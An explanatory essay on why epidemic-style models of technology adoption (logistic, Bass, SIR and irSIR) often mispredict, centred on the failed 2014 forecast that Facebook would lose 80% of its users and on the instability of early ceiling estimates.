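# Why epidemic-style models of technology adoption and abandonment often mispredict

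## How contagion models describe adoption and abandonment

Contagion models of technology adoption assume that people catch a new product or practice from one another, so the more people already use it, the likelier the next person is to take it up. Some versions also include recovery, in which users lose interest and drop out, much as patients get over an infection. Companies use these models to plan production and stock for new products, and economists use them to summarize how quickly farms and factories change their methods. Other researchers have applied them to the spread of scientific ideas and the rise and fall of websites.

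Contagion models fit past adoption curves well, but their forecasts have a much poorer reputation, partly because of a well-known 2014 prediction that Facebook would lose 80% of its users within a few years. The equations behind both the fits and the forecasts are short, and readers don't need calculus to follow what each term does.

### Where the models came from

The S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off, came to the study of technology from biology. Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, traces its symmetric form, the logistic curve, to the biologists Pearl and Reed, who were looking for laws of population growth, and to Alfred Lotka's 1924 treatise on mathematical biology. Between the wars, the economists Simon Kuznets and Arthur Burns found that growth slowed in the same way in one industry after another.

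In *Hybrid Corn*, the founding study of technology adoption, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed in the United States, by state and by smaller crop-reporting district. Each curve summarized an area's history by its origin (when adoption began), slope (how fast it spread) and ceiling (where it stopped). In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) dated the start of adoption in each area to the year hybrids covered 10% of its corn acreage. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois reached that level in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did so only after 1948. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100% of the acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but they had stopped at 30 to 60% in the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where they were profitable only on better or irrigated land.

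Griliches explained all of this mainly by profit. Seed producers went first to the districts where they could sell the most seed. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than the older varieties almost everywhere, so they added more bushels on good land, and farmers there switched faster. He also tried indexes of living standards, the sort of variable sociologists favored, but they did not explain the differences between states. The literature's founding study therefore used the epidemic curve but gave contagion little role in explaining adoption.

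Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study applied the approach to twelve innovations in four industries. In Metcalfe's account of the derivation, Mansfield started with the fraction of firms not yet using an innovation that will adopt it in the next period. He assumed that this fraction depends on the share of firms that have already adopted, the innovation's profitability and its cost. Because the exact form of that dependence is unknown, he approximated it with a Taylor series (a sum of progressively finer corrections) and dropped the corrections of third order and above. With a suitable starting condition, the result is a logistic curve. Mansfield found that it took 5 to 10 years on average for half the firms in an industry to use an important innovation, and that profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in the speed of adoption.

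*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Bass, 1969), the standard reference in marketing, relates the timing of a consumer's first purchase to the number of previous buyers. Frank Bass tested the idea on historical data for eleven consumer durables, where it matched the size and timing of the sales peak well. He also made a long-range forecast for color television.

Another line of work borrowed more literally from medicine. In 1927 Kermack and McKendrick divided a fixed population into people who could catch a disease, people who had it, and people who had recovered or otherwise dropped out of the epidemic. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, describe how Goffman and Newill later applied this scheme to science. In their model, ideas are the infectious material, and written articles carry them between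 people. A scientist who takes up an idea and publishes on it is infected, and one who stops has recovered. Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, applied the scheme to social networks such as MySpace and Facebook, reasoning that people usually join because their friends have.

### The logistic and Bass curves

The logistic equation is

dU/dt = rU(1 − U/L)

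Here U is the number of users at time t, and dU/dt is how fast that number is growing. L is the ceiling, the number who will ever adopt, and r is the growth rate. When users are few, U/L is close to zero, the bracket is close to 1, and the number of users grows by a constant percentage, like money at compound interest. As U approaches L, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth stops. The number of users grows fastest when U is half of L. The solution is U = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the date of that halfway point and e is about 2.718. Griliches interpreted r by the time adoption takes to climb from 12% to 88% of the ceiling, which is four years when r is 1 a year and eight years when r is 0.5.

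One way to justify this equation is word of mouth. If each person who has not adopted hears about the technology at a rate proportional to the number of current users, the result is the logistic equation. Vitanov and Ausloos point out that with no users there is nobody to hear from, so the curve can only begin at a date when some users already exist.

Bass's equation gets around this by letting some people adopt on their own:

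dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, so 1 − F is the share who have not yet adopted. The second bracket is the rate at which each of those remaining people adopts. Its constant part, p, is the coefficient of innovation and covers people who respond to advertising or their own curiosity. Its other part, qF, grows with the number of earlier adopters, and q is the coefficient of imitation. Multiplying F by the ceiling, written m in the Bass model, gives the number of people who have adopted. With p set to zero, the equation becomes a logistic with growth rate q. With q set to zero, everybody responds to broadcast information alone, and adoption is fastest on the first day.

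Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models, give the solution and the date at which new adoptions peak:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If q is smaller than p, there is no later peak and sales only decline from launch. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, a teaching note for marketers, mention blockbuster films as the typical case.

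Marketers commonly quote p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year as averages for past products. With these values, q/p is 12.67, and dividing its logarithm, 2.54, by p + q = 0.41 puts the peak in new adoptions at about 6.2 years. The share who have adopted by then is (q − p)/2q, or 46%. Each holdout adopts at a rate of 3% a year at launch, and imitation raises that to about 20% a year by the peak. The rate keeps rising afterwards, but new adoptions fall because fewer holdouts remain.

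| Years after launch | Adopted so far (% of ceiling) | New adopters per year (% of ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 15 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 33 | 10.4 |
| 6.2 | 46 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 81 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 97 | 1.1 |

Only about a fifth of the adopters on this curve adopt through p and the rest through imitation, but p still strongly affects timing. Lilien and colleagues give the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. Imitation is only slightly stronger than in the case above, yet the formula puts the peak at 2.8 periods instead of 6.2.

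### The SIR model

The epidemic model of Kermack and McKendrick, usually called SIR after its three groups, needs three equations:

dS/dt = −βIS/N

dI/dt = βIS/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The model divides a population of N people into S susceptible, I infected and R recovered. In Cannarella and Spechler's version for websites, S counts people who might join, I counts current users, and R counts people who have left for good or refused to join in the first place. The infection rate β (beta) is the rate at which one user would recruit others if everybody were still available. Since only a fraction S/N is available, each user recruits at the rate βS/N. The recovery rate γ (gamma) is the rate at which users quit, so the average stay is 1/γ. Each person who leaves one group enters the next, so the three equations sum to zero and the population stays fixed. A fixed population is a fair simplification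 for a disease outbreak lasting a few months, but it is much less reasonable for a website that runs for decades, while children grow up and whole countries come online.

In the middle equation, user numbers grow as long as S/N is larger than the threshold γ/β, and shrink once it is smaller. Vaccination campaigns work by pushing the susceptible share below that threshold before an outbreak starts.

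Suppose the infection rate is four times the recovery rate. The threshold is then one quarter, so the number of users peaks when a quarter of the population has yet to join. Some of the three quarters who joined have already left by that point. To find out how many, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time from the problem, and add up the changes from a start at which almost everyone is susceptible. The result is

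I/N = 1 − S/N + (γ/β) ln(S/N)

When S/N and γ/β are both one quarter, the formula gives 0.75 − 0.35, so use peaks at about 40% of the population, by which time another 35% have already quit. Setting I to zero in the same formula gives the final state, in which 98% of people have joined at some point and no users remain.

| Ever joined (% of population) | Using it now | Already left |
|---|---|---|
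| 25 | 18 | 7 |
| 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 75 | 40 | 35 |
| 90 | 32 | 58 |
| 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 98 | 0 | 98 |

The number of users rises faster than it falls. If the average user stays two years (γ = 0.5 a year) and β = 2 a year, the number doubles about every five and a half months at first and halves about every year and a half late in the decline.

The SIR and Bass models differ in what happens to people after they join. Nobody leaves in the logistic and Bass models, whereas everyone who joins in the SIR model later leaves for good. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) relates the SIR and Bass models through a general model with a recovery rate. The Bass model is the special case in which that rate is zero, so it has no former users.

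The choice of model therefore determines part of the forecast before any data are fitted. A Bass curve always predicts that the number of new adopters will eventually fall, but no choice of p, q and m makes it predict a fall in the total. An SIR curve with a recovery rate above zero always predicts an eventual collapse, however strong the growth in the data it was fitted to. So does Cannarella and Spechler's variant, in which contact with people who have left leads users to leave.

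Langrené and colleagues describe an intermediate version, a Bass-type model with an extra term, −μF when written in shares, where μ (mu) is the rate at which adopters stop. People who stop return to the pool of potential adopters and may adopt again. With the same p and q as before and 10% of users quitting each year, adoption settles at about 76% of the ceiling. A steady inflow of new susceptible people, which Goffman and Newill allowed for in their model of science, can also keep the number of infected above zero indefinitely. The forecaster's choice of equation determines which of these endings the model predicts, and none is more mathematically natural than the others.

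### What a forecast needs

A forecast from these equations requires a ceiling, one or more rates, an exit term and a series of data. Any one of these can be wrong, even if the model fits past data well.

The ceiling matters most in a long-range forecast, but it is often the number with the least evidence to support it. Lilien and colleagues advise marketers to estimate it separately, for instance by surveying people about their long-term intention to buy, and to estimate only p and q from sales. Griliches got good fits from constant ceilings in nearly all areas, but warned that better hybrids, better corn markets or large changes in acreage would shift the ceiling.

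Four observations are enough to estimate the rates in a Bass model, p and q, by regression. Reliable estimates take longer, and by the time a company has them it has usually made the investment decisions that the forecast was meant to guide. Forecasters therefore usually borrow p and q from earlier products. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications from 15 articles, related the coefficients to the type of innovation, the country and the estimation method, and proposed a way of combining those results with new data as they arrive. But the borrowed values are skewed toward successful products because, as Lilien and colleagues note, the records describe products that caught on, and little is known about the sales patterns of those that failed.

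*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to total adoptions of household solar panels and projected adoptions in later quarters that the fit had not used. The projections missed by 47% on average, compared with 16% for the study's best model, which represented the decisions of individual households. The paper attributes the Bass model's errors to the early stage of adoption, which had not yet taken on the S-shape that the Bass equation fits. By the peak-time formula, with time counted in quarters, the fitted coefficients (p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046) imply that new adoptions would peak about 24 years after the start.

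The exit term is even harder to estimate while a technology is growing. At the start of an SIR curve nearly everyone is susceptible, so the number of users grows at the rate β − γ, and early data can be used to estimate only that difference. An infection rate of 2 a year with a recovery rate of 0.5 produces the same early growth as an infection rate of 1.5 with no recovery. The first curve ends with nobody using the technology, and the second ends with the entire population using it.

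The data must measure the same quantity as the model's equation. The Bass model describes first purchases and leaves out repeat and replacement buying, so fitting it to total sales gives misleading results once early buyers start replacing what they bought. In the SIR model, I stands for current users. Companies often don't publish those figures, so Cannarella and Spechler used weekly Google searches for a site's name as a proxy. Counts of registered accounts are easier to get, but they correspond to a different column of the table above. In that example, a company that published the number of people who had ever signed up would report growth from 75% to 98% of the population while its current users fell from 40% to zero.

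## The 2014 forecast that Facebook would lose 80% of its users

In January 2014 John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler, two graduate students in mechanical and aerospace engineering at Princeton University, posted a paper online forecasting that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. No journal had reviewed it. Within a week *Science*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Guardian* had covered it. *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, lists headlines from as far away as Tehran, several of which repeated the 80% figure.

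The paper is short and describes nearly every step, so a reader can trace the forecast's failure to particular choices of data, equation and test case.

### Searches in place of users

Cannarella and Spechler took their weekly search figures from Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term on a scale where the busiest week is 100. Google rounds these scores to whole numbers, so to get finer data they downloaded shorter, overlapping periods and rescaled each one to match its neighbor in the week where the periods overlapped.

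Unlike counts of registered accounts, search counts leave out people who have stopped visiting a site. They also agreed with other evidence in two rough checks. Searches for MySpace rose in 2005, peaked between 2007 and 2008 and fell from 2009 to 2011, which matches the site's known history. Searches for Facebook overtook those for MySpace around April 2008, the month Facebook reportedly passed MySpace in worldwide traffic.

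But both checks cover years when most people reached these sites through a web browser. The number of searches is the number of users multiplied by the searches each user makes, so fitting a model of users to search data works only if the number of searches per user stays constant. If a site's users increase by 16% while searches for it fall by 10%, searches per user have dropped by 22%, and a curve fitted to the searches will wrongly show it losing users.

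Cannarella and Spechler cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches for flu-related terms, as a precedent for their method. But in the winter of 2012–13, a year before their paper appeared, Flu Trends estimated about twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded. Heavy news coverage of flu that winter probably led many healthy people to search for it. Flu Trends had tracked the official counts well while people's search habits stayed roughly the same, much as searches for MySpace had tracked use of MySpace.

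### Leaving as something people catch

Cannarella and Spechler found the SIR model's fixed quitting rate, γ, implausible for a social network. Nobody joins planning to leave after a set time, they argued, and people lose interest when their friends do. They pointed to research on mobile phone customers, who were more likely to leave a network if their contacts had left. So they multiplied the exit term by R/N, the share of the population that has already quit or refuses to join, and wrote ν (nu) for the new rate:

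dS/dt = −βIS/N

dI/dt = βIS/N − νIR/N

dR/dt = νIR/N

They called this the infectious-recovery SIR model, or irSIR. A user's chance of quitting starts close to zero, when almost nobody has left, and rises toward ν as more users leave.

The change makes the peak much higher. In the earlier SIR example, with an infection rate four times the recovery rate, use peaked at about 40% of the population. In the irSIR model, with β four times ν and one person in a thousand opposed to the site at the start, use peaks at 99%, because hardly anyone meets a former user until nearly everyone has joined. Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam give the formula for that peak in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks* (2016), and think near-total uptake is a realistic possibility for tools such as email.

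Cannarella and Spechler fitted both models to weekly searches for MySpace, choosing the starting values and rates that minimized the sum of the squared weekly gaps between curve and data. The SIR model's best fit had an error of 16,700 and missed the shoulders of the search curve. The irSIR model's best fit had an error of 4,330, about 75% lower. The irSIR model has one more adjustable number, the initial number of resisters, but with hundreds of weekly observations, one extra number would not normally reduce the error that much. Searches for MySpace did roughly follow the irSIR curve.

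The two fits give very different estimates of how many potential users MySpace had. On a scale where the busiest week of searches equals 100, the SIR fit implies a population of 322 and the irSIR fit a population of 93. The estimate changes more than threefold depending on how the forecaster assumes people leave.

Cannarella and Spechler described the MySpace result as validating their model. But they fitted the curve to the whole history, including the collapse, which shows only that the equation can describe a collapse after it has happened. The paper includes no backtest, such as fitting the model only to data up to 2007 and checking whether it predicted the collapse.

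The authors also tested their model on only one network, MySpace. They chose it because it was among the largest networks to have gone through a full rise and fall, and because this happened after January 2004, when Google's search data begin. In a *Slate* article that the Australian broadcaster SBS reprinted as *No, Facebook is not Myspace*, Will Oremus asked what reason there was to think the model worked for any other network. A single case chosen because it collapsed can't show how often social networks collapse, which a forecaster needed to know to predict Facebook's future.

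### Why the equation always ends at zero

The irSIR equations imply that Facebook will eventually lose its users, whatever data they are fitted to. In the first equation, the number of potential users (S) can only fall, because people leave that group and nobody joins it. In the third, the number of former users (R) can only rise, because nobody who quits comes back.

In the middle equation, the number of users grows only while βS is larger than νR, that is, while S/R is larger than ν/β. Because S falls and R rises, S/R keeps dropping and eventually passes below ν/β. From then on, the number of users shrinks by a fraction (νR − βS)/N per unit of time. This fraction grows as more people leave, so the number of users falls toward zero.

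Whatever the values of β and ν, the site eventually empties if even one person in a billion is opposed at the start. If R starts at exactly zero, nobody can ever catch the urge to leave, and the whole population ends up using the site forever. Cannarella and Spechler wrote that under their model all online social networks should eventually decline, and they held the small initial group of resisters ultimately responsible for the abandonment. The Facebook data could determine only when the collapse would come and how steep it would be.

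### The fit to Facebook

The authors then fitted the irSIR model to searches for "Facebook" from January 2004 to the start of January 2014. They arbitrarily defined the end of a network's life as the date when use falls to 20% of its maximum. Besides the best-fitting curve, they reported the earliest and latest collapse dates among curves whose squared error was at most 15% higher.

| Curve | Exit rate ν (per week) | Initial resisters (per million people) | Squared error | Falls to 20% of peak |
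|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 8.2% | 0.001 | 1,530 | July 2014 |
| Best fit | 5.0% | 2.4 | 1,340 | January 2015 |
| Latest | 2.7% | 410 | 1,540 | February 2016 |

The paper gives slightly inconsistent dates for the predicted loss. For the best fit, the date is December 2014 in the text and January 2015 in the table. The conclusions give a range, "between 2015 and 2017", which ends about a year after the latest date from any of the curves. The paper does not explain the extra year. Newspapers reported this range, the least precise of the three versions.

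A rough calculation with the fitted values shows how the model produces its date. In January 2004 it has 64 users per million people. Their number grows by 3.4% a week, doubling about every 21 weeks, and half the population has joined by the middle of 2009. The resisters, about two per million, have little effect at this stage. Once most people are users, the number of leavers grows by 5% a week, doubling every 14 weeks. Use peaks around the middle of 2012, with 99% of the population on the site and only 0.4% having left. Continued growth brings the leavers to half the population two years later and 80% by January 2015.

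The forecast date depends heavily on how many people opposed Facebook when it started and how fast their number grew, and the data barely constrain either. The initial group of resisters is about 400,000 times larger in the curve with the latest date than in the curve with the earliest, yet the two fit almost equally well. The 15% margin is a chosen cutoff, with no stated probability that the truth lies inside it.

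All the information about decline came from roughly one year of data. Cannarella and Spechler explained that they could estimate the initial number of resisters and the exit rate only because searches had dropped during that year. If they ignored the data after 2012, they noted, a Facebook that stayed at a constant size indefinitely was also a possible solution. They took this to mean that the real decline was more likely to be slower than their best fit than faster. A reader could fairly go further and conclude that the forecast of collapse depended on the tenth year of searches, since the first nine were compatible with no decline.

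The authors had also adjusted the data for that tenth year. In early October 2012, searches for Facebook jumped by about 20% in under a week and stayed up. The authors decided that the jump was an artifact of an update to Google's search algorithm, and they removed it by multiplying every later figure by 0.804. A smaller jump in searches for Twitter at the same time gave this some support. But they admitted that they knew of no public explanation of how the update could have changed the search counts, and according to the title of the news report they cited, it affected 0.3% of English-language queries.

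The adjustment changes how 2013 compares with 2012. The adjusted score after the jump is 81, which looks like a loss of a fifth from the 100 before it, but the unadjusted score is 101. Both versions show the same percentage decline during 2013, because the adjustment only multiplies scores by a constant. Still, if Google's counts could shift by a fifth in a week for reasons nobody could explain, a slower drift over the following months was weak evidence that people were leaving Facebook. Oremus also noticed that the authors discarded the spike but built their forecast on the dip.

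According to its acknowledgments, the paper grew out of a talk titled "The social network disease: epidemiology and the demise of Facebook", given at a Princeton research symposium in 2012. That title referred to Facebook's demise before the year of falling searches that the forecast depended on.

### What Facebook's user counts showed

Facebook had been a listed company since May 2012 and reported its active users to investors every quarter. Oremus pointed out that Cannarella and Spechler cited a 2009 study of MySpace to support their claim that such data were hard to obtain. They also cited Facebook's earnings call for the third quarter of 2013 as evidence that younger users were drifting away.

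| December | Monthly users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.23 billion | 757 million |
| 2014 | 1.39 billion | 890 million |
| 2017 | 2.13 billion | 1.40 billion |
| 2023 | 3.07 billion | 2.11 billion |

During 2013, the year when searches fell, Facebook reported a 16% rise in monthly users and a 22% rise in daily users. The decline phase that the model fitted had not begun. An 80% loss from the end-of-2013 level would have left about 250 million people. In December 2014, the month the paper's text gave for that loss, Facebook counted more than five times as many. By the end of 2017, it counted more than eight times the 250 million (Facebook, 2018).

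The last exact figure for Facebook alone is the 3.07 billion monthly users that Meta (2024) reported for the end of 2023. According to Statista, the site had never had a year-over-year drop in active users up to that point, and the company then stopped publishing the number. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors on the first-quarter call (Meta, 2026) that Facebook's daily and monthly users were still growing, and on the second-quarter call (Meta, 2026) that it had more than 2 billion daily users. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives a figure of 3.64 billion daily users, but that combines Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp.

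The usual explanation for why searches fell while use grew is the mobile phone. In Facebook's early days people often got to the site by typing its name into Google, but by 2014 most of them opened an app instead, according to Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* (2014). Oremus gave the same explanation and a simpler one, that people no longer needed Google to find a site they already knew.

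Facebook's figures fit the mobile explanation well. Monthly users on mobile devices rose by 39% during 2013, to 945 million. Subtracting them from the total shows that the number of people who used Facebook only on a computer fell by a quarter, from about 380 million to about 285 million, around the time searches were dropping. This doesn't prove that the move to phones caused the drop in searches, especially since some mobile users went through a phone's browser and could still have searched.

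### The parody from Facebook's data scientists

Facebook data scientists Mike Develin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor replied on January 23, 2014, in a note called "Debunking Princeton." They applied what they called the paper's "robust methodology" to Princeton University. Google Scholar results for "Princeton" were falling, and they projected that the number would reach zero around 2020. They also found that universities with higher Google Trends scores tended to have more undergraduates. Because Princeton's score had been declining for years, they projected that the university would lose half its students by 2018 and have none by 2021. Searches for "air" were falling too, so they projected that the planet would have no air by 2060.

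The joke exposes flaws in two of the paper's steps. A correlation between searches for something and its size does not mean that it shrinks whenever searches do, and extending a downward line gives no reason to think that the decline will continue. Also, Google Trends measures searches for a term relative to all searches, so an established name's score can fall simply because people are using Google for more other things.

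But the data scientists did not address the contagion argument. City A.M. objected in *No Facebook, you haven't just debunked Princeton* that people have no reason to log on to a social network if few of their friends use it, so a small loss of users can snowball. Universities and air don't depend on people's friends in that way. MySpace had gone from 75.9 million monthly visits in the United States in 2008 to obscurity by 2011. The article argued that the comparison was bad, not that the Princeton forecast was right, and it noted that investors had already been alarmed when Facebook disclosed a decline among young US teenagers.

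The parody was also too hard on search data. The Daily Dot suggested that it may have gone too far in mocking the idea that search trends can indicate anything, and a reader commenting on Language Log observed that searches are a more sensible measure for a social network than for a university much older than Google. Searches had followed MySpace's rise and fall reasonably well. The problem with using them for Facebook was that people were changing how they reached the site at the time.

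Another commenter complained that Facebook could have answered with facts instead of ridicule. Six days later, without mentioning the paper, Facebook published its results for 2013, and the user counts in them refute the paper much better than the parody did.

### Versions in which use can last

Other researchers went back to the equations to see whether contagious leaving has to end in an empty network. Cooney and colleagues confirmed that in the original irSIR model it does. They then let former users become open to joining again, at a rate α (alpha). With S, I and R now standing for shares of the population, and ν kept for the exit rate, their version is

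dS/dt = −βSI + αR

dI/dt = βSI − νIR

dR/dt = νIR − αR

In the third equation, the group of former users stops changing when νI equals α, so the share of people using the network eventually settles at α/ν. If α is at least ν, everyone ends up a user. If α is zero, the model reduces to the original, and use of the network collapses.

Cooney and colleagues ran this model with β = 0.05 and ν = 0.03, raising α from zero in steps of 0.005. Use settled at a sixth of the population when α was 0.005, at half when it was 0.015, and at the whole population when it was 0.03. The curves were essentially identical during the growth phase and separated only around the point where the original model peaks, because the early growth rate is β whatever the value of α.

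The same formula gives a sense of how fragile the Facebook forecast was, even if one accepts its data. At the best-fitting exit rate of 5% a week, if former users became open to rejoining after 40 weeks on average, half the population would be using Facebook in the long run, and its early growth rate would be the same. The paper excludes this possibility only by defining people who have left as having no intention of returning.

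A second extension replaces people instead of winning back former users. New potential users enter the population at the same rate as people of every kind leave it. Cooney and colleagues give the example of Facebook's early days, when registering required a university email address and each year brought a new class of students. If turnover is slow, the lasting share of users is again the turnover rate divided by ν. This extension changes the Facebook forecast much less, because ordinary population turnover is slow. With 2% turnover a year, the fitted exit rate would leave less than 1% of people on the site.

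Adding such terms does not always remove the forecast of decline. Xiang Zhu's team included both turnover and returning users in a model of the Chinese networks Renren and Sina Weibo and still predicted a near-term downturn in both, according to a summary by Cooney and colleagues. A group in Japan kept the irSIR equations but counted users of a rival network as "recovered" (R), and used the model to describe how Facebook displaced the Japanese site Mixi. Under that definition, it makes sense for recovery to be contagious, since people who have moved to the rival recruit their friends. But a forecast of collapse then needs a rival, and Cannarella and Spechler named none for Facebook.

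In *Is this the end for Facebook?*, DeLegge and Wangler (2017) examined the forecast in the year it was due to come true, using a model that allows for a changing population and for people who leave and later return. They report that roughly 80% of the world's internet users had a Facebook account at the end of 2014. In a fixed population, that would leave little room for growth, but monthly users more than doubled over the next nine years.

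Better data alone would not have made the 2014 forecast accurate, because Facebook's user counts were still rising, which was consistent with both a later collapse and a lasting audience of billions.

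## Why early data do not reveal where growth will stop

A ceiling is hard to forecast even for a technology that nobody ever gives up, because the ceiling barely affects the counts while growth is fast. In the logistic equation, the number of users U grows at the rate rU(1 − U/L), where L is the ceiling. When 5% of the eventual users have joined, the term in brackets equals 0.95, and if the ceiling were twice as high, it would equal 0.975. A forecaster therefore has to distinguish a 5% slowdown in growth per user from a 2.5% slowdown, often in data with errors of several percent, and a wrong answer doubles or halves the forecast.

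### What three counts imply

A logistic curve has three unknowns (the ceiling, the growth rate and the date of the midpoint), so three counts are just enough to fix it. The calculation is easier with reciprocals. On a logistic curve, 1/U falls toward 1/L, and the gap between them shrinks by the same fraction in every period. For three counts at equal intervals, y0, y1 and y2, the square of the middle gap therefore equals the product of the outer two:

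(1/y1 − 1/L)² = (1/y0 − 1/L)(1/y2 − 1/L)

Solving for the ceiling gives

L = [y1²(y0 + y2) − 2·y0·y1·y2] / (y1² − y0·y2)

An S-curve through counts of 100, 200 and 390 in successive periods has a ceiling of 4,000. If the third count is 380, the ceiling is 2,000. If it is 400, there is no ceiling, because a number that doubles every period is growing exponentially. If it is above 400, the calculated ceiling is negative, which means that no S-curve passes through the points.

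| Count | Ceiling 2,000 | Ceiling 4,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Third | 380 | 390 | 400 |
| Fourth | 662 | 726 | 800 |
| Fifth | 1,022 | 1,251 | 1,600 |
| Sixth | 1,376 | 1,932 | 3,200 |

An undercount and an overcount of the same size have unequal effects on the estimated ceiling. If the true ceiling is 4,000, a third count that is 10 too low halves the estimate, while one that is 10 too high makes the model predict growth without limit.

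The same formula is much less sensitive to errors later in the curve, because by then the slowdown is large compared with the errors. Counts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 also imply a ceiling of 4,000, but a 2.5% error in the last count moves the estimate only to about 3,720 or 4,320.

More early counts help average out errors, but it remains hard to estimate the ceiling separately from the midpoint. Early on, the logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential curve L·e^(−rt₀)·e^(rt), where L is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the date of the midpoint. The ceiling and the midpoint affect this curve only through the product L·e^(−rt₀), so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early curve practically unchanged.

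Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, used this algebra to explain why early forecasts of COVID-19 totals varied so widely. They fitted logistic curves to French case counts from March 4 to March 20, 2020. Leaving out the first days changed the forecast much less than leaving out the last days. They then fitted 100 curves each for Britain, France and Italy, each time replacing the latest count with a random number drawn from around it, with a standard deviation of 20%. For Britain, where the epidemic was at an early stage, the curves spread so widely that they showed little except that growth was exponential. The spread was narrower for Italy, where the epidemic was further along. Similar changes to the first or middle count made very little difference.

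### A ceiling for the American population

In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States, in effect making a forecast from three counts. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reports that they arrived at the equation independently of Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician who had published it 75 years earlier.

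Pearl and Reed used the censuses from 1790 to 1910. Their curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790 (3.929 million), 1850 (23.192 million) and 1910 (91.972 million), and putting those three counts into the formula above gives their ceiling of 197.27 million.

Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, checked the forecast thirty years after its last data point. It was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. Because of the 1940 error, they fitted a second curve to all sixteen censuses, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. They judged that both curves fitted the counts very well but declined to say which would do better in 1950.

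The table sets both curves beside the census counts in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*, in millions.

| Year | Census | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 120.1 |
| 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 | 132.8 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 |
| Ceiling | | 197.3 | 184.0 |

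By 1970 the country's population had passed both estimated ceilings. The extra thirty years of data had moved the estimate in the wrong direction, and the older curve was closer to the count in every later census.

Pearl and his colleagues had always said that a population would keep to its curve only if nothing seriously altered the circumstances of its growth, and that if something did, they would fit a new curve. That condition is reasonable, but it didn't help them interpret the discrepancy in 1940. They wrote that they could not know whether it was a minor fluctuation or the start of a different trend.

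### Estimates that drift as data arrive

Marketing researchers noticed a similar instability in the Bass model, which requires estimating the ceiling m along with the coefficients of innovation, p, and imitation, q. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) begin *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* by noting that published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of people who had already adopted by the last observation. This is odd because it implies that those products were about to run out of new customers just when data collection stopped.

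"Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models" (1997) refitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, the estimate of q (the imitation coefficient) fell by about 10%, and the estimate of p (the innovation coefficient) rose by about 15%. If those averages held over a longer period, a doubling of adoption would raise the estimated ceiling by about 40%. A company that refitted the model every year as adoption grew would keep raising its estimate of the market's size.

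Van den Bulte and Lilien tested whether such drift arose because the Bass model was wrong for these products. They generated artificial data from the model, so the equation was correct by construction, and the estimates still drifted by about the same amount. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, the series was shorter or adoption was further from its ceiling. In conditions typical of marketing, the method could underestimate m and p by 20% each and overestimate q by 30%.

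These errors are hard to spot before the peak because they partly cancel out until then. With the average coefficients that marketers quote (p = 0.03 and q = 0.38), new adoptions peak after 6.2 years at about 11% of the ceiling per year. With all three errors, they peak after 5.8 years at nearly the same height. The curves differ much more after the peak. In year ten, 6.3% of the true market adopts, while the biased curve predicts 4.0%.

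Van den Bulte and Lilien attributed the problem to ill-conditioning, which means that the data contain too little information for the number of quantities the model has to estimate. Several combinations of m, p and q fit almost equally well, and small errors determine which one fits best. They accepted that real changes, such as a growing population or changing economic conditions, can also make the estimates drift. But when they modified the model to allow for such changes in six innovations, the drift got larger.

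If fitted ceilings are usually too low, a forecaster might favor higher ones. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, advises fitting the S-curve several times with different weights on the data points and favoring the result with the highest ceiling. It explains that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that larger errors in the data make this worse.

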